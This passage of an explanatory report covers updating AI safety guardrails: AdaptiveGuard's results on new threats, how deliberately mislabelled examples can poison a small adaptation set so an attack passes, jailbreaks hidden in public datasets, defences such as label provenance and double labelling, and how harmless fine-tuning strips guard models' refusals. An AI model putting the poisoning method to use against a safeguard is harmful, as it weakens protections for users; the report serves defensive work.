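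These results come from updates that used only attack prompts. A guardrail that had learned to block anything oddly written would have done just as well on the held-out attacks, and tests on the familiar prompts wouldn't have revealed the problem.

Real traffic would also add many harmless prompts to the updates. The reported precision and recall imply that the detector flagged about 3.5% of familiar prompts as new. At that rate, if 1% of requests were new attacks, nearly four in five flagged prompts would be familiar. If an update labelled every flagged prompt as an attack, most of its labels would be wrong.

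### A guardrail in daily use

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for updating a guardrail that the security company Sangfor runs for its customers. Staff confirm each new threat and collect at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless, and the system retrains the guardrail. Each threat takes about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the old manual process.

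The table gives F1 on real traffic for six threats found between April and June 2026.

| New threat | Original guardrail | After the update for that threat | AdaptiveGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.7 | 93.6 |
| False claims about territory | 21.6 | 99.0 | 18.8 |
| Misinformation about physical harm | 61.0 | 99.2 | 70.1 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 98.6 | 86.4 |
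| Role-play | 84.1 | 98.4 | 94.5 |
| Mathematical notation | 58.0 | 97.0 | 92.5 |

AdaptiveGuard did well on prompts disguised in new ways but never adapted to the two kinds of misinformation, because those prompts look ordinary and its detector didn't flag them. For such topics, Sangfor relies mainly on customers to notice what the guardrail lets through.

Harmless training examples matter as much as harmful ones. The original guardrail blocked 66.9% of harmless role-play prompts, so its main fault there was overblocking. After an update with both kinds of example, it blocked 1.7%. Scores on six general safety tests barely changed over the six updates. The system failed on one of 15 threats, an attack in a language for which the models generate poor training data.

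### Who might supply bad labels

Adapting a model with a small sample gives each label a lot of influence, so an attacker could manipulate the model by tampering with the adaptation set. Five wrong labels make up 5% of an adaptation set of 100, but only 0.005% of a training set of 100,000.

Random labelling mistakes partly cancel out, but someone who mislabels examples deliberately can do more damage. Suppose eight of the 100 examples show the same new kind of attack, and five of them are labelled "harmless". For near-identical inputs, the usual loss is lowest when the predicted probability of harm equals the share labelled harmful, so the model learns to give this attack a probability of 3/8, or 38%. With a threshold of 50%, it lets the attack through.

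An ordinary accuracy test would probably miss this. If the attack makes up 1% of traffic, overall accuracy falls by at most one point, far less than a few hundred random test cases can detect. Class weights can increase the harm, since one wrong label in a class with ten times the normal weight counts as ten wrong labels.

Several people could have both the opportunity and a motive to corrupt the adaptation data. Users who report mistakes can report correct decisions as wrong. An annotator may take a bribe to mislabel cases or, when paid by the item, may label them without reading them. Someone who steals an annotator's password can also submit false labels. A supplier may help to label the data that a hospital uses to decide whether to keep the supplier's product. Outsiders can also influence which cases reach the annotators, because many selection methods favour inputs that are unusual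 or that the model is uncertain about, and anyone can send those.

Jailbreaks mislabelled as harmless can also enter the training data through public datasets. Piet and colleagues took their harmless prompts from a collection of real conversations. They checked 1,200 of these prompts that had drawn toxic replies and found 54 jailbreaks. These may not have been planted deliberately, but a team that used the data without checking it would have trained its detector to allow them.

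### Defences for a small adaptation set

The first defence is to record who gave each label, when, and through which account or tool, as well as who supplied the input. If one source turns out to be bad, the team can remove its labels and retrain. Because fine-tuning on 100 labels takes so little compute, the team can also leave out each source in turn, retrain, and compare the results. If detection of one kind of attack improves sharply without a single annotator's labels, someone should read those labels.

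Double labelling catches wrong labels directly, provided the second reader can't see the first answer and the first reader can't tell which cases will get a second look. If five of 100 labels are wrong and a second reader checks k of them at random, the chance of checking at least one wrong label is

$$1-\binom{95}{k}\Big/\binom{100}{k}$$

That is 68% if 20 labels are read a second time and 97% if 50 are. At $10 a reading, 50 second readings cost $500. The earlier advice to buy single readings for training applies when labels are wrong only through honest mistakes or honest disagreement among experts, so it doesn't hold for labels from people the team has no reason to trust. If a check finds a suspicious label, the team should have all the labels from that source read again.

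Trusted test cases need to come through a different channel from the adaptation set. Otherwise the same person can mislabel both, and the damaged model will pass the test. The test cases should cover each kind of attack separately. One useful precaution, described in *Persona Guardrail* (2026), is to keep all variants of one attack campaign on the same side of the data split. In the paper's labelling procedure, a stronger model judges each unlabelled request without seeing the guardrail's decision, and independent reviewers settle the disagreements and check a sample of the agreements. Reports from live traffic can start an investigation but never change the active policy automatically.

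A team can also limit how far the weights may move, with a distance penalty, a low learning rate or a small LoRA. This reduces the harm that a few wrong labels can do, though it holds back the correct ones as well. Some designs keep the damage in one place instead:

- *LiSA* (2026) leaves the guardrail's weights fixed and stores lessons from user reports in a memory. It applies a broad lesson only when enough reports support it.
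- *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) trains a separate model for each new threat and freezes the existing ones. Only the router, which decides which model sees a request, has to change.
- Ming and colleagues retrain from the same base model each time, using all the data they have kept. If a round goes wrong, they can discard it completely.

Ming and colleagues also keep human confirmation at the start of each round, partly to make the system hard to poison. That seems sensible, but they don't try to poison the system in their main experiments.

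### When harmless training weakens a safeguard

Correct labels and harmless examples don't guarantee a safe update either. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three guard models on 2,000 harmless examples. IBM's Granite Guardian refused 85% of harmful test prompts before fine-tuning and none afterwards. For WildGuard, the attack success rate rose from 9.2% to 17.1%.

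The refusal figures are rough because they come from 20 prompts and a keyword search. LlamaGuard's refusals rose from 5% to 15% on the same measure, a change from one prompt to three. But Granite Guardian's fall from 17 refusals to zero is too large to be chance. Its answers neither refused the harmful requests nor helped with them, so software that blocks requests only after a clear "unsafe" might let them pass.

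Penalising changes to how the models internally process harmful and harmless prompts brought Granite Guardian's refusal rate back up to 75%. It also cut the success rate of attacks on WildGuard to 3.6%, below the original figure. But again, one category got worse while the average improved. For one type of physical harm, attacks on WildGuard succeeded 10% of the time with the penalty, up from 0% without it.

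A small change in a model's activations does not prove that the model is still safe after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changed WildGuard's activations the least of the three models, by the researchers' measure, yet its refusal rate fell from 35% to 5%.

Updates that last for a single task carry a similar risk. Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) found in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* that test-time training can make a language model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

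A team therefore has to rerun its safety tests after every update, even those unrelated to safety. The tests should include every kind of harmful request the model is supposed to refuse and harmless requests that resemble them, and should check that other software can still read the model's answers. Ming and colleagues release an update only if F1 on the new threat is at least 95 and F1 on each earlier threat has fallen by no more than 5 points since the previous version. Under this rule, F1 on an earlier threat could still fall by 30 points over six updates, so the team should also compare every new version with the first one it approved.
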